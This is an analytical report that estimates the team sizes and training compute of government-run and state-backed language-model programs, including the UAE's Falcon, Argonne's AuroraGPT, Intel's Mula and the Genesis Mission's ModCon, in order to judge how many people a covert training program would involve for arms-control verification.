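# Team sizes of government and sovereign AI model training programs

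## What a government training team is and how it can be counted

Large language models are AI systems that learn to predict text by training on a very large amount of it, and can then answer questions, write code and do office work. Companies train most of them, but governments also train some through public laboratories, universities and supercomputing centres. Governments often publish their models along with the names of the people who made them.

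Those open programs are relevant to arms control. If states agreed to restrict the training of the most powerful models, one of them might go on training in secret. Its chance of keeping the secret would depend partly on how many people had to know, which is why some verification proposals rely on insiders coming forward. Nobody publishes the roster of a secret program, so we have to use open ones to estimate how many people a state would need to train a large model in secret. Open programs are an imperfect guide because their managers have no reason to keep the team small and good reason to credit everyone who helped.

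Government efforts differ in who employs the staff. In a state-run program, a government body or public laboratory trains the model with its own people. Argonne National Laboratory, part of the United States Department of Energy, began one such program, AuroraGPT, in March 2024 to build models for scientific research, and Argonne scientists lead all eight of its working groups, according to Argonne's *Project Overview*. In a state-backed program, the government pays or lends its computers, while companies, universities or consortia do the work. For example, researchers at Swiss universities trained the model in *Apertus* (2025) on a national supercomputer. A laboratory director can count a state-run team from the payroll, but the people in a state-backed program may work for several employers, and some are students who will leave within a year or two.

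### The stages of the work

The work starts with data. Engineers collect text, remove duplicates and junk, split the rest into tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and choose the mixture, or how much of each kind of text to train on. Most of this is labour, but one person can make the few decisions involved. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) credits seven people with acquiring the text and one with the pretraining mixture. Hakim Hacid, chief researcher at the Emirati laboratory that makes the Falcon models, said in Capacity's *Inside Falcon* that his team spent a lot of time building the right data set.

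Pretraining comes next and is usually the longest and most expensive stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next token across the whole corpus, and after each batch of predictions the software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Research engineers design the model, write the code that spreads the job over hundreds or thousands of chips, and watch the run for crashes and instability. A very small team can do this work. For the German-English model, the same four people are listed under all five training tasks, which range from developing the software to emergency debugging, and a fifth person is listed under one. *Orca* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a model with a robotics branch, lists three people under pretraining, and *Apertus* lists twelve. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, lists fourteen under a wider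 heading that includes architecture, infrastructure and training method.

Some teams then add mid-training, which continues the same training on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. Post-training follows, in which people prepare example answers and graded exercises and train the model on them to follow instructions, reason or refuse requests. This stage tends to have the most people listed. *Apertus* lists 35 people for post-training, nearly three times its pretraining group, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models, lists 30 under post-training data and 11 under pretraining data. This is probably because post-training is easy to divide, so one person can work on mathematics while another works on refusals, whereas a pretraining run is a single job.

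Evaluation, the testing of the model during and after training, does not always require extra people. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an earlier open model, lists nine evaluators, all of whom also worked on another stage.

Administrators and technicians keep the chips, network and cooling running, usually for many users at once, and contributor lists include them inconsistently. Some lists also include managers. *K2-V2* lists two project managers separately from two people credited with concept, design and leadership. The *Orca* list includes four people for product and operations and two for brand management, so being named in a technical report does not prove that someone worked on the training.

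The core contributors in *K2-V2* show how the stages overlap. Supervised fine-tuning, which appears in the table, is the part of post-training in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

| Stage in *K2-V2* | Names listed |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 12 |
| Mid-training data | 7 |
| Training and infrastructure | 8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8 |
| Evaluation | 9 |
| Project management | 2 |
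| Concept, design and leadership | 2 |
| All entries | 48 |
| Different people | 23 |

Adding up the stages would give a core group twice its real size, because some people are listed under more than one stage. Similarly, the three data teams in *K2-Horizon* have 58 entries but only 35 people. The error would be small in *Apertus*, which has 72 entries for 65 people across pretraining, pretraining data and post-training, because most of its contributors worked in only one area.

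### Four ways of counting

The narrowest count covers the core training team, the people who prepare the data, write and run the training code, and decide how the model is trained. Technical reports seldom use exactly this category. The closest term is "core contributor", which each laboratory defines for itself. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for people who worked on the model for at least two-thirds of the project's runtime, and uses "contributor" for those who worked on it for at least one-fifth. *Imagen 3* (Baldridge, Bauer and colleagues, 2024), Google's report on an image generator, applies it to individuals with "significant impact throughout the project" and sets no minimum time. Core teams of fifty under these two definitions may therefore represent quite different amounts of work.

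Named contributors are all the people the report lists, regardless of how much time they gave. This count is the easiest to get but also the easiest to misread. For example, Wang and colleagues list nine outside experts as consultants, but the list doesn't show whether each gave a month or an afternoon.

Full-time equivalents (FTE) measure labour rather than the number of people. UNCTAD's *Employed in R&D in FTE* defines the figure as the hours that people spend on research and development in a period, usually a year, divided by the hours that a person conventionally works in that period. Two people working half time count as one FTE. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a standard guide to research statistics, separates FTE from headcount, and also separates the staff of the organisation doing the research from external personnel. The distinction between staff and external personnel matters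 in a state-backed program because the funding ministry may employ almost none of the people who do the training. An FTE figure normally has to come from grant records or time sheets, because author lists don't record hours.

The widest count is everyone who knows about the program. No technical report contains it.

The four counts can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A public laboratory spends a year training a model that it has not yet announced. Fifteen people do the core work full time. Twenty more spend a quarter of their time cleaning data and testing the model, and another twenty-five, including students, computing staff and senior advisers, contribute a fifth of theirs. The technical report will name all sixty. Their time adds up to 15 + (20 × 0.25) + (25 × 0.2) = 25 FTE. Another 140 people know about the project: 50 managers and colleagues at the laboratory, 40 people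 at the computing centre, 30 officials who approved the money and 20 employees of suppliers. The correct count is therefore 15 core staff, 60 named contributors, 25 FTE or 200 people who know about the project, depending on what is being measured.

If the laboratory marked its list by Meta's rule, an outsider could estimate the person-years, but only within a wide range. Fifteen core contributors working at least two-thirds of the year, and forty-five others working at least a fifth, come to at least 10 + 9 = 19 person-years. If the core group worked all year and the others worked just under two-thirds of it, the total would be close to 45. The true figure is 25. The estimate also treats a share of the project's runtime as a share of each person's working week, and Grattafiori and colleagues do not claim that the two are the same.

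The core team is the best guide to how many specialists a state would have to find, and FTE is the best guide to what their labour would cost. The 200 is the relevant number for secrecy.

A state running a covert program, one hidden from the other parties to an agreement, would try to reduce that last number by telling people less. Witting participants know what the program is for, while unwitting ones only do a task within it. A technician who replaces failed chips can see that a very large job is running without learning what it is. A contractor who removes duplicates from a web archive may assume that the customer is building a search engine. Pretraining engineers are much harder to keep unaware, because they need to know what kind of model they are training and how big it is. But even they might not know that the training breaks an agreement if their superiors had told them that inspectors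 had approved it. The witting group could therefore be larger than the core team, because it includes officials and managers, or in principle smaller. Unwitting participants still pose some risk to the state, because people who don't know the secret may talk freely about their work.

### The size of the training run

Team sizes say little without the size of what the team trained. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, in floating-point operations or FLOP. For each token, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter to make its guess, one multiplication and one addition. Working out the correction takes about twice as many again. That makes six, and hence the approximation that Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out, from a research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models:

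training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Text counts each time the model is trained on it. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. For these models, the formula uses only the active parameters, the ones a token passes through.

A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. If it were a mixture of experts with 20 billion active parameters, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an analyst who mistakenly used all 100 billion parameters would overstate the compute fivefold.

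Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time, and the fraction of peak speed they actually reach. Epoch AI puts that fraction at around 30 to 50 percent for large training runs. If each chip peaked at 10¹⁵ operations per second and reached 40 percent of that speed, training the 100-billion-parameter model would take about 1,700 chips a hundred days. This method is useful for public programs because they sometimes report their supercomputer time.

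Both methods normally cover only the final training run, not the experiments. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI judges that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 once experiments are included. Staff also spend time on those experiments, so two teams with equal final runs may have done very different amounts of work.

For comparison with the frontier, Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. The invented model would need less than a third of GPT-4's compute and little more than a hundredth of Grok 4's. The GPT-4 estimate is uncertain because it relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. Epoch AI's documentation uses it as an example of a "speculative" estimate, for which the 90 percent interval extends by a factor of about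 31 in either direction.

All 33 models on Epoch AI's list of publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP come from companies. The closest to a government model is from Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, at an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The list has no models from 2026, so a public program may have reached that threshold since. On this evidence, the teams listed in rosters of open state programs worked well below the frontier, and a count of fifteen people at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not establish how many a run eighty times larger would need.

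There seems to be no published estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. Grok 4 was still the largest known run on an Epoch AI page that carries survey data from July 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and described its training run as the company's largest ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the training) at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At the chip speed and efficiency assumed above, 100,000 chips would match Grok 4 in about 145 days, or in half that time if the chips were twice as fast, but the Axios account is not enough for an estimate because it gives neither the type of chip nor the length of the run. The formula does not help either, because OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter count, according to Artificial Analysis, which compares commercial models, and the European Union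 form on which OpenAI reported its training data requires only a range.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has also published log-perplexity scores, which measure how well its pretrained models predict text. Training FLOP cannot be calculated from these scores, because better methods improve them without extra compute. An estimate therefore has to rely on the trend. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs a year after Grok 4 would use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though no developer has confirmed a run of that size.

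## What author lists show about the UAE's Falcon models

Falcon is a family of open language models from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a public laboratory in Abu Dhabi. TII belongs to the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council, which oversees technology research in the United Arab Emirates, according to TII's *Falcon Team*. *Falcon Team* does not include a staff total, so an estimate of the team's size has to start from the names on Falcon's technical reports.

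Secondhand lists of those names contain errors. LLMpeople's *Technology Innovation Institute*, an entry in an unofficial database of AI researchers, lists 37 people at the institute. It identifies two of them as coauthors of the Falcon Mamba report, but the report names neither. The reports themselves are a better source, although the first two give different employers for some of the same people.

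### Who trained the first models

TII's first Falcon models had 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters and were trained from December 2022 until sometime in the first half of 2023. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, June 2023) describes the filtered web text that became most of the training data. Its footnotes place four of the nine authors at TII and five at LightOn, a French AI company. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, November 2023) reports on the models. It has 14 authors, including all nine from the June paper, and lists TII as the only affiliation. Someone who read only the November paper would think that a state laboratory had trained Falcon entirely with its own staff.

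Almazrouei and colleagues also published a list of who did what. The table combines this list with the affiliations from June. An ablation tests whether one part of the training matters by changing it, and inference means running the finished model.

| Task | Names listed | Of these, at LightOn in June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed training code | 2 | 2 |
| Pretraining | 3 | 3 |
| Hardware correctness | 3 | 3 |
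| Inference | 3 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 1 |
| Web data | 5 | 2 |
| Curated data | 5 | 1 |
| Data ablations | 5 | 3 |
| Architecture ablations | 6 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning | 6 | 4 |
| Evaluation | 3 | 2 |
| Paper writing | 5 | 4 |
| Leadership | 3 | 1 |
| All entries | 52 | 32 |
| Different people | 14 | 5 |

The LightOn group made up about a third of the authors but received more than 60 percent of the contribution entries. Only its members were credited with the training code and with pretraining, which was credited to Baptiste Pannier, Julien Launay and Daniel Hesslow. People from TII received most of the credits for data preparation and two of the three for leadership.

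The LightOn employees may have joined TII between June and November, which would explain the single affiliation on the later paper. But the June affiliations are better evidence of who employed people during the training, because they date from about when it ended. The first Falcon falls between a state-run and a state-backed program, since a public laboratory put its name on the models and shared the leadership, while a company's employees ran the pretraining. An inspector who checked TII's payroll in early 2023 would probably not have found any of the three people running the pretraining.

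Experience probably helps explain how three people could pretrain a model of that size. TII was bringing in people who had already worked on a model almost as big as the one it wanted. Almazrouei and colleagues cite the 2022 report on BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and Hesslow was one of that report's many coauthors. He and Launay had also worked together on a 2022 study of which model designs and training objectives work best.

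Preparation helped too. The team started writing its tools in August 2022, four months before training began, and built both the data pipeline and the training code from scratch. The code divides the work among the chips in three ways at once: copies of the model process different text, several chips share the arithmetic within each layer, and different groups of chips hold different layers. The team tested its choices on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, which 32 to 64 chips could train overnight or in a few days. It also based the architecture on Google's PaLM, with small changes. Inventing a new kind of model would probably have required more researchers.

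Even if all 14 authors had worked full time from August 2022 through June 2023, they would have put in only about 13 person-years. Their actual total could be lower, since some may have worked part time, and the estimate leaves out anyone the paper does not name.

### The computing and the rented cloud

TII trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 6 × 1.8 × 10¹¹ × 3.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Almazrouei and colleagues report 43,500 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so their figure also comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

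Falcon 180B used about a fifth of the training compute in Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-4, which came out the same year. Almazrouei and colleagues called Falcon 180B's pretraining run the largest openly documented one of its time. So in 2023 a state laboratory with 14 named authors, five of them from a contractor, trained a model with roughly a fifth of the compute used at the frontier. Frontier compute has since grown, and Grok 4 used about 130 times as much as Falcon 180B.

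TII rented up to 4,096 A100 chips from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, instead of using its own supercomputer. The team chose cheaper machines, with less memory per chip and slower connections between chips than it might have had elsewhere, and wrote its training code to cope with them. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives a measured speed of about 150 trillion operations a second for each A100 when training the next Falcon model. At that speed, 4,096 chips would need about 71 days to train Falcon 180B, or longer if the team had fewer chips for part of the run.

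The author list shows little of Amazon's contribution. Almazrouei and colleagues thank the AWS team for helping them scale up to 4,096 chips, but name only one member, Olivier Cruchant. They also thank eight other people for discussions. None of these nine people is an author, and the acknowledgement doesn't show how many other Amazon employees helped.

Renting chips from Amazon made TII's team smaller, because Amazon did work that TII would have had to staff if it owned the machines. It also meant that a foreign company knew who the customer was, how many chips it used and for how long. This does no harm in an open project, but a state that wanted to hide a training run would have to lie to the supplier, trust it to keep the secret, or buy the chips and employ the technicians itself. The last option would make its own team larger.

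### The teams after 2023

Most of the first team does not appear in later Falcon reports. Malartic and colleagues list 17 authors for Falcon2-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model, and only three of them were on the November 2023 paper. All three were TII staff in June 2023. None of the five people from LightOn is listed as an author in this report or in the later Falcon reports that name individuals.

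*Falcon Mamba* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 7 billion parameters and a new kind of architecture. It lists seven authors, none of them from the original 14. *Falcon-H1* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2025) lists 27 authors, of whom only Ruxandra Cojocaru, who worked on data in 2023, was among the original 14.

Absence from a list does not prove that someone had left TII, since they may have moved to another project there. There is a little more evidence that Guilherme Penedo, who handled web data for the first models, had left. He was first author of a 2024 paper on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and none of his coauthors appeared on these Falcon author lists. The Falcon Mamba team then used part of a FineWeb dataset to train its model.

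The second team was more stable. The seven Falcon Mamba authors are the first seven names on the Falcon-H1 list, and eight of the 17 people from Falcon2-11B are on it too. *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) lists ten authors, eight of whom had worked on Falcon-H1. So TII seems to have lost or released nearly all of its first pretraining specialists within about a year and then built a group that stayed together. The Falcon2-11B and Falcon Mamba reports list TII as the only affiliation, but so did the first Falcon paper, so this doesn't prove that contractors were no longer involved.

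The later staff may also have come from abroad. Jingwei Zuo, first author on both Falcon Mamba and Falcon-H1, took his first degree in China and finished his doctorate in France in 2022, according to *Jingwei Zuo*, a profile on NVIDIA's developer website. His colleague Dhia Eddine Rhaiem studied engineering and applied mathematics at École Centrale in France, according to NVIDIA's *Dhia Eddine Rhaiem*. A foreign degree doesn't establish where someone was living when TII hired them, and two profiles are too few to estimate what share of the staff came from abroad. But they suggest that TII still employed people trained in France after the LightOn group had left.

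Both profiles describe generalists. Zuo's work runs from architecture and data to large-scale training and deployment, and Rhaiem has worked on infrastructure, data pipelines, pretraining and post-training. This fits the 2023 list, where Hesslow and Launay each have eight entries. A small team needs people who can do several jobs, and fewer such people are available to hire.

### Whether the team grew as the models shrank

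After Falcon 180B, TII turned to smaller models. Hakim Hacid, its chief researcher, told Capacity that the aim was to let people run Falcon on their own devices instead of in the cloud. Because TII made the change for users, it isn't evidence that TII lacked the staff for another very large model.

| Model | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 14 |
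| Falcon2-11B (2024) | 5.5 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ | 17 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B (2024) | 5.8 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 7 |

Falcon2-11B used about a tenth of the compute of Falcon 180B and has three more authors. Falcon Mamba used about a fifteenth of the compute of Falcon 180B and has half as many authors. Across these three models, there is no sign that the number of authors rises with compute.

Falcon-H1's largest model has 34 billion parameters, less than a fifth of Falcon 180B's, while the Falcon-H1 author list is almost twice as long. But the largest training run may have shrunk much less than the parameter counts suggest, because smaller models often train on much more text. TII used 14 trillion tokens for Falcon 3, a family of models from late 2024, according to Capacity. Training the 34-billion-parameter model on that much text would take about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three-quarters of the total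 for Falcon 180B. Training it on 18.5 trillion tokens would take as much compute as Falcon 180B.

Falcon-H1's author list is probably longer because the project involved more kinds of work. The models come in six sizes, with base versions and versions trained to follow instructions, and TII released more than 30 variants in all. They cover 18 languages and combine the attention mechanism of most language models with the state-space method of Falcon Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. The 2023 paper deals mainly with pretraining and leaves most of the fine-tuning for later. Some of the growth from 14 to 27 authors may therefore come from reporting more stages of work, rather than from needing more people for a pretraining run.

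A short author list can understate how many people a model required. *Falcon Mamba* lists seven authors, who trained the model mostly on data that the Falcon2-11B team had already prepared and used the 2023 tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) unchanged. The Falcon2-11B team had taken most of its data pipeline from the first team. Seven is a fair count of the people who made one more model at a laboratory that already had the data, but it is too low for a laboratory starting from nothing.

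*Falcon-H1R* lists ten authors, and the same caution applies to that count. They took TII's existing Falcon-H1 model with 7 billion parameters and improved its reasoning through post-training, first by training it to imitate worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They ran the first stage on 256 H100 chips, which are newer and faster than the A100. Of the seven people who made Falcon Mamba, only Hacid is on this list, which suggests that TII had by then separated its pretraining and post-training staff to some degree. A state could likewise start from a published model and skip pretraining and the specialists who do it, but its results would depend partly on how good that model was.

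### K2 and Jais

Abu Dhabi has state-linked programs outside TII. The K2 models come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). The K2-V2 report lists 23 core contributors, close to Falcon-H1's 27 authors. K2-Horizon has 35 people in its three data teams alone, more than any Falcon report names for a whole project. The university may credit people more generously or assign more of them to data work, but the lists don't show which. Jais, a model for Arabic and English, came from a partnership of MBZUAI with Inception, an Abu Dhabi company, and Cerebras, an American chip maker. An author count for Jais would therefore mix employees of all three, much as the first Falcon paper mixed TII's people with LightOn's.

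### What the Falcon author lists leave out

The author lists leave out people who would matter a good deal in a secret program because they could know about it. The lists don't include the officials at the Advanced Technology Research Council who approved the money or the managers who signed the contracts with LightOn and Amazon. The number of these people is unknown, but a state could hardly rent 4,096 chips without a few of them knowing why. LightOn's managers presumably also knew what five of their employees were doing for TII.

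TII's data came largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and later from datasets that other researchers had published. The people who made these sources saved TII a lot of labour without having to know that Falcon existed. A secret program could use the same material, so the growth of open data and software reduces the number of people a state has to tell about it.

*Falcon Perception* (2026), which describes a model that finds and outlines objects in images, lists only "Falcon Vision Team, TII" on its title page, with no individual names. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the byline how many people are on the team or whether they overlap with the language-model group.

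Each author list covers a single project, which makes turnover easy to miss. The longest Falcon list has 27 names, but the reports from June 2023 to January 2026 name 48 different people in total. (Matching exact spellings gives 51, because three authors spell their names differently across reports.) If the program had been secret, everyone who left would still have known about it, so the state would have had to keep far more people quiet than it employed on any one model.

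## What organisation charts show about United States national laboratories

The public record on AuroraGPT, Argonne National Laboratory's language model, mostly covers managers, whereas the Falcon reports name the people who did the work and few of their managers. Argonne does not seem to have published a technical report listing AuroraGPT's contributors, so outsiders have to rely on slides that name the project's leaders and only a handful of the people under them.

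### How many people work on AuroraGPT

Argonne pays for AuroraGPT as an internal project, according to a September talk by Thakur (2025). The money comes from Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) funds, which a national laboratory can spend on research of its own choosing. In a December talk, Foreman (2025), one of the two people in charge of training, listed the leaders of all eight working groups.

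| Working group | Leaders named, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Planning | 6 |
| Data | 2 |
| Training | 2 |
| Evaluation | 3 |
| Post-training | 2 |
| Inference | 1 |
| Communications | 2 |
| Distribution | 1 |
| All places | 19 |
| Different people | 18 |

Thakur's slide from September has 16 people in 18 places. Bo Li in evaluation and David Martin in communications are the two later additions.

Other slides identify a few of the workers. Thakur cites a paper on AdaParse, software that extracts text from scientific PDFs and uses its most computationally demanding methods only on the difficult ones. The paper has 13 authors, eight of whom are not on either list of leaders. Foreman also credits Marieme Ngom with writing the optimizers, the methods that adjust a model's parameters during training. That makes 27 people named in connection with the project.

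The headcount is probably higher than 27, because most of the working groups must have members who don't appear on the slides. The FTE figure could be much lower, because several leaders have other large jobs. Michael Papka directs the computing centre that runs Argonne's supercomputers, and Venkat Vishwanath, who leads training with Foreman, is also the centre's lead for AI and machine learning, according to MeriTalk's *DOE's Argonne Lab Debuts AI Inference Service for Researchers*. If the 27 spent an average of a quarter of their time on the project, they would total about 7 FTE.

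Argonne National Laboratory has apparently never published a total headcount for the project. Argonne's *About the Organization* mentions "diverse specialists" in eight groups but gives no number. A budget would help set an upper limit, since the project got its supercomputer time separately and probably spent most of its money on staff, but no budget seems to be public either. The likeliest size is a few dozen people, most of them part-time, though the public record does not rule out a hundred.

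The ten laboratories under the Department of Energy's Office of Science have 28,445 personnel, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission* (2026), so the 27 named people are about one in a thousand. Even a hundred people would be hard to notice from outside, and an inspector could not tell from staff totals alone whether a laboratory was training a model.

A headcount can also easily be far too high if it includes event volunteers or the staff of consortium members. On 28 February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine national laboratories tested AI models on more than 2,800 of their own research problems. Thakur lists this event under AuroraGPT's evaluation work, but the scientists were volunteers, and the models they tested came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trillion Parameter Consortium, an international network for sharing methods of building scientific models,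 had more than 80 member organisations by October 2024. Those members coordinate loosely and run their own projects, so their staff are not part of Argonne's team.

### The plan for a trillion parameters

Argonne originally hoped to build a much bigger model. Undated slides from the Trillion Parameter Consortium, which mention Meta's Llama 2 and so date from July 2023 at the earliest, describe a planned series of models with 7, 70, 200 and 1,000 billion parameters. The planners estimated that the largest would need about 6 trillion tokens and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They expected Argonne's Aurora supercomputer to perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so training would take 2 million seconds, or about a month allowing for interruptions.

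The planners also expected that somebody would have to watch the run day and night and restart it quickly, because large models had crashed 10 to 30 times during training. Covering all 168 hours in a week takes more than four full-time workers, or five or six once holidays and illness are included. The planners expected a month of computing to take three or four months because of interruptions and competition for the machine. They called post-training the least developed part of the plan and hoped that public models could eventually replace some of the human judges.

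The results so far are small by comparison. Foreman reports a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens and a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 7 trillion. Each took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP:

6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² = 6 × 2 × 10⁹ × 7 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²²

The trillion-parameter model would have needed nearly 500 times as much. Even Falcon 180B used about 45 times as much as either AuroraGPT model.

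Argonne had already scaled back its ambitions for the project by the time it described the work to users of its supercomputers. The case study in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* gives a target range of 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters and describes one finished model.

### Why the models stayed small

Software slowed the team down. Aurora uses Intel chips, so the team had to adapt training programs that it was already running on Nvidia chips. The difficulties Foreman lists include brand-new hardware, missing support in existing software, and a network and file system that became unstable at large scale, partly because of other users. The original program also spent about an hour indexing 2 trillion tokens before each training run could start, which meant a long wait with every attempt to find a bug in the data pipeline. The team cut the wait to two minutes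 by rewriting the program to use many processors at once. It also adapted the design of Meta's Llama 3, changing the sizes of its inner layers to suit Aurora's chips. These problems explain why the first model took time, but the team solved enough of them to finish it.

Machine time better explains the size. Aurora has 10,624 nodes with 12 GPU tiles each, or 127,488 tiles in total. Each tile is half of an Intel chip, and software treats it as a separate processor. Argonne trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 64 nodes, or 0.6 percent of the machine. It ran the smaller model on 256 nodes and then 520.

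Aurora was fast enough for a much larger model. Foreman and other researchers ran a weather model called AERIS on about 121,000 tiles, nearly the whole machine, at 10.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, half the speed the early planners assumed. At that speed, all of Aurora could train AuroraGPT-7B in a little over two hours and the trillion-parameter model in about 45 days. A language model might run less efficiently than AERIS, and Aurora might not run as reliably for weeks as it did for a short demonstration. But the main difficulty would be getting all of Aurora for 45 days when scientists in many other fields depend on it.

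A state trying to hide a very large job on a shared scientific supercomputer would have to turn away the usual users, who would know that something had taken their place in the queue. It could give them a false reason or use a machine with no outside users, which would cost more.

The project's purpose also mattered. On its project page, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility calls AuroraGPT a "pilot project" for developing methods that other scientists can use. Researchers can learn a lot about preparing data and adapting software from a model with 7 billion parameters. They can also test whether adding scientific papers to ordinary web text makes a model better at science, which is one of the project's stated aims. They do not need a frontier model for either, and they can compare their results with commercial models instead of trying to beat them.

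There is less evidence that Argonne had too few people. TII credited only three people with pretraining Falcon 180B, which has about 25 times as many parameters as AuroraGPT-7B. But two of those three had already worked together on large language models, while Argonne's two training leaders had other projects and were working on an unfamiliar machine. A shortage of experienced people may have delayed a larger run, but hiring more staff would not have produced one unless Argonne had also given the project far more of Aurora's computing capacity.

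### What four people at Intel did on the same machine

A much smaller group has also trained language models on Aurora. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes five models called Mula and has four authors, all at an Intel laboratory in India. Mula counts as a state-backed program, whereas AuroraGPT is state-run, because the United States government supplied the computing for Mula but a company did the training.

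Four of the five Mula models are mixtures of experts, so the usual formula uses only their active parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT-7B | 7 billion | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Mula-1B | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Mula-7B | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² |
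| Mula-20B | 20 billion | 2.4 billion | 100 billion | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| Mula-100B | 100 billion | 7.6 billion | 100 billion | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| Mula-220B | 220 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 6.0 × 10²¹ |

The largest Mula model has far more parameters than AuroraGPT-7B but used only a fourteenth as much compute. Vooturi and colleagues trained it on less than half a token per parameter because they wanted to show that their software could handle a model of that size, and training it on the full 4 trillion tokens would have taken 40 times as much compute. All five Mula runs together used about 7.4 × 10²² FLOP, slightly less than AuroraGPT-7B alone.

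The same caution applies to the number of chips. Vooturi and colleagues trained the models on 3,072 tiles. They used 12,288 tiles, about a tenth of Aurora, only to measure how well training the largest model scaled. Increasing the number of tiles 32-fold, from 384 to 12,288, made training about 29 times as fast. This good result suggests that a few people who knew Intel's chips well could solve Aurora's software problems.

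Those few people could take most of what they needed from others. The dataset came from the Allen Institute for AI, which had already collected and cleaned it. The architecture, which had published code to start from, and the training recipe, including most of the learning-rate settings, also came from the institute. The institute had also released copies of its own model from different points in training. The Intel team compared its 7-billion-parameter model with these copies during training, which was an easy way to check that the new software worked. The finished model averaged 67.0 percent on nine standard tests, against 68.5 percent for the original.

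Argonne provided the supercomputer and the people who run it, and Vooturi and colleagues thank the laboratory for its "continued support". They report no post-training, so they did not need people to write example answers or grade responses. They mainly built the training library, wrote faster code for mixtures of experts, and prepared existing text for training.

They also automated much of the work that the early planners wanted people on shift to do. Their software starts each run with some spare nodes. If a node fails, the software replaces it with a spare and restarts from the last saved copy. It keeps two copies in case the machine fails while overwriting one. It also checks every processor for invalid numbers, because a faulty node can ruin the model without stopping the job. Someone still has to deal with problems the software does not recognise, but five or six people working in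 shifts may no longer be necessary.

Four people is therefore a reasonable team size for engineering a modest pretraining run when the data, design and machine already exist. It is too small for a project that has to assemble its own data. Argonne wanted to use about 100 million scientific papers, and the AdaParse paper on extracting text from PDFs has more than three times as many authors as the Intel paper. The Intel work also doesn't show what four people could do at a larger scale, since Falcon 180B took more than 100 times as much compute as the biggest Mula run.

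### ModCon and the Genesis Mission

Since November 2025, most new AI work at the national laboratories has come under the Genesis Mission, a federal program that aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The Department of Energy runs the program, and all 17 of its laboratories take part. Rick Stevens of AuroraGPT directs ModCon, the mission's consortium for AI models. ModCon's name and long staff lists suggest a large organisation for training models.

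*What is ModCon?*, a Department of Energy slide deck from April 2026, names the members of three of ModCon's four core teams. The fourth team handles partnerships and intellectual property.

| ModCon team | Work | People named |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline AI research (BASE) | Shared AI tools for other teams | 46 |
| Best practices (BPSW) | Advice on using AI in research | 23 |
| Data brokers and standards (DBS) | Finding, describing and preparing data | 28 |
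| Different people | | 92 |

The best-practices team says it has 23 members from 11 laboratories, but the people it names come from 12. The total of 92 allows for five people who are on two teams.

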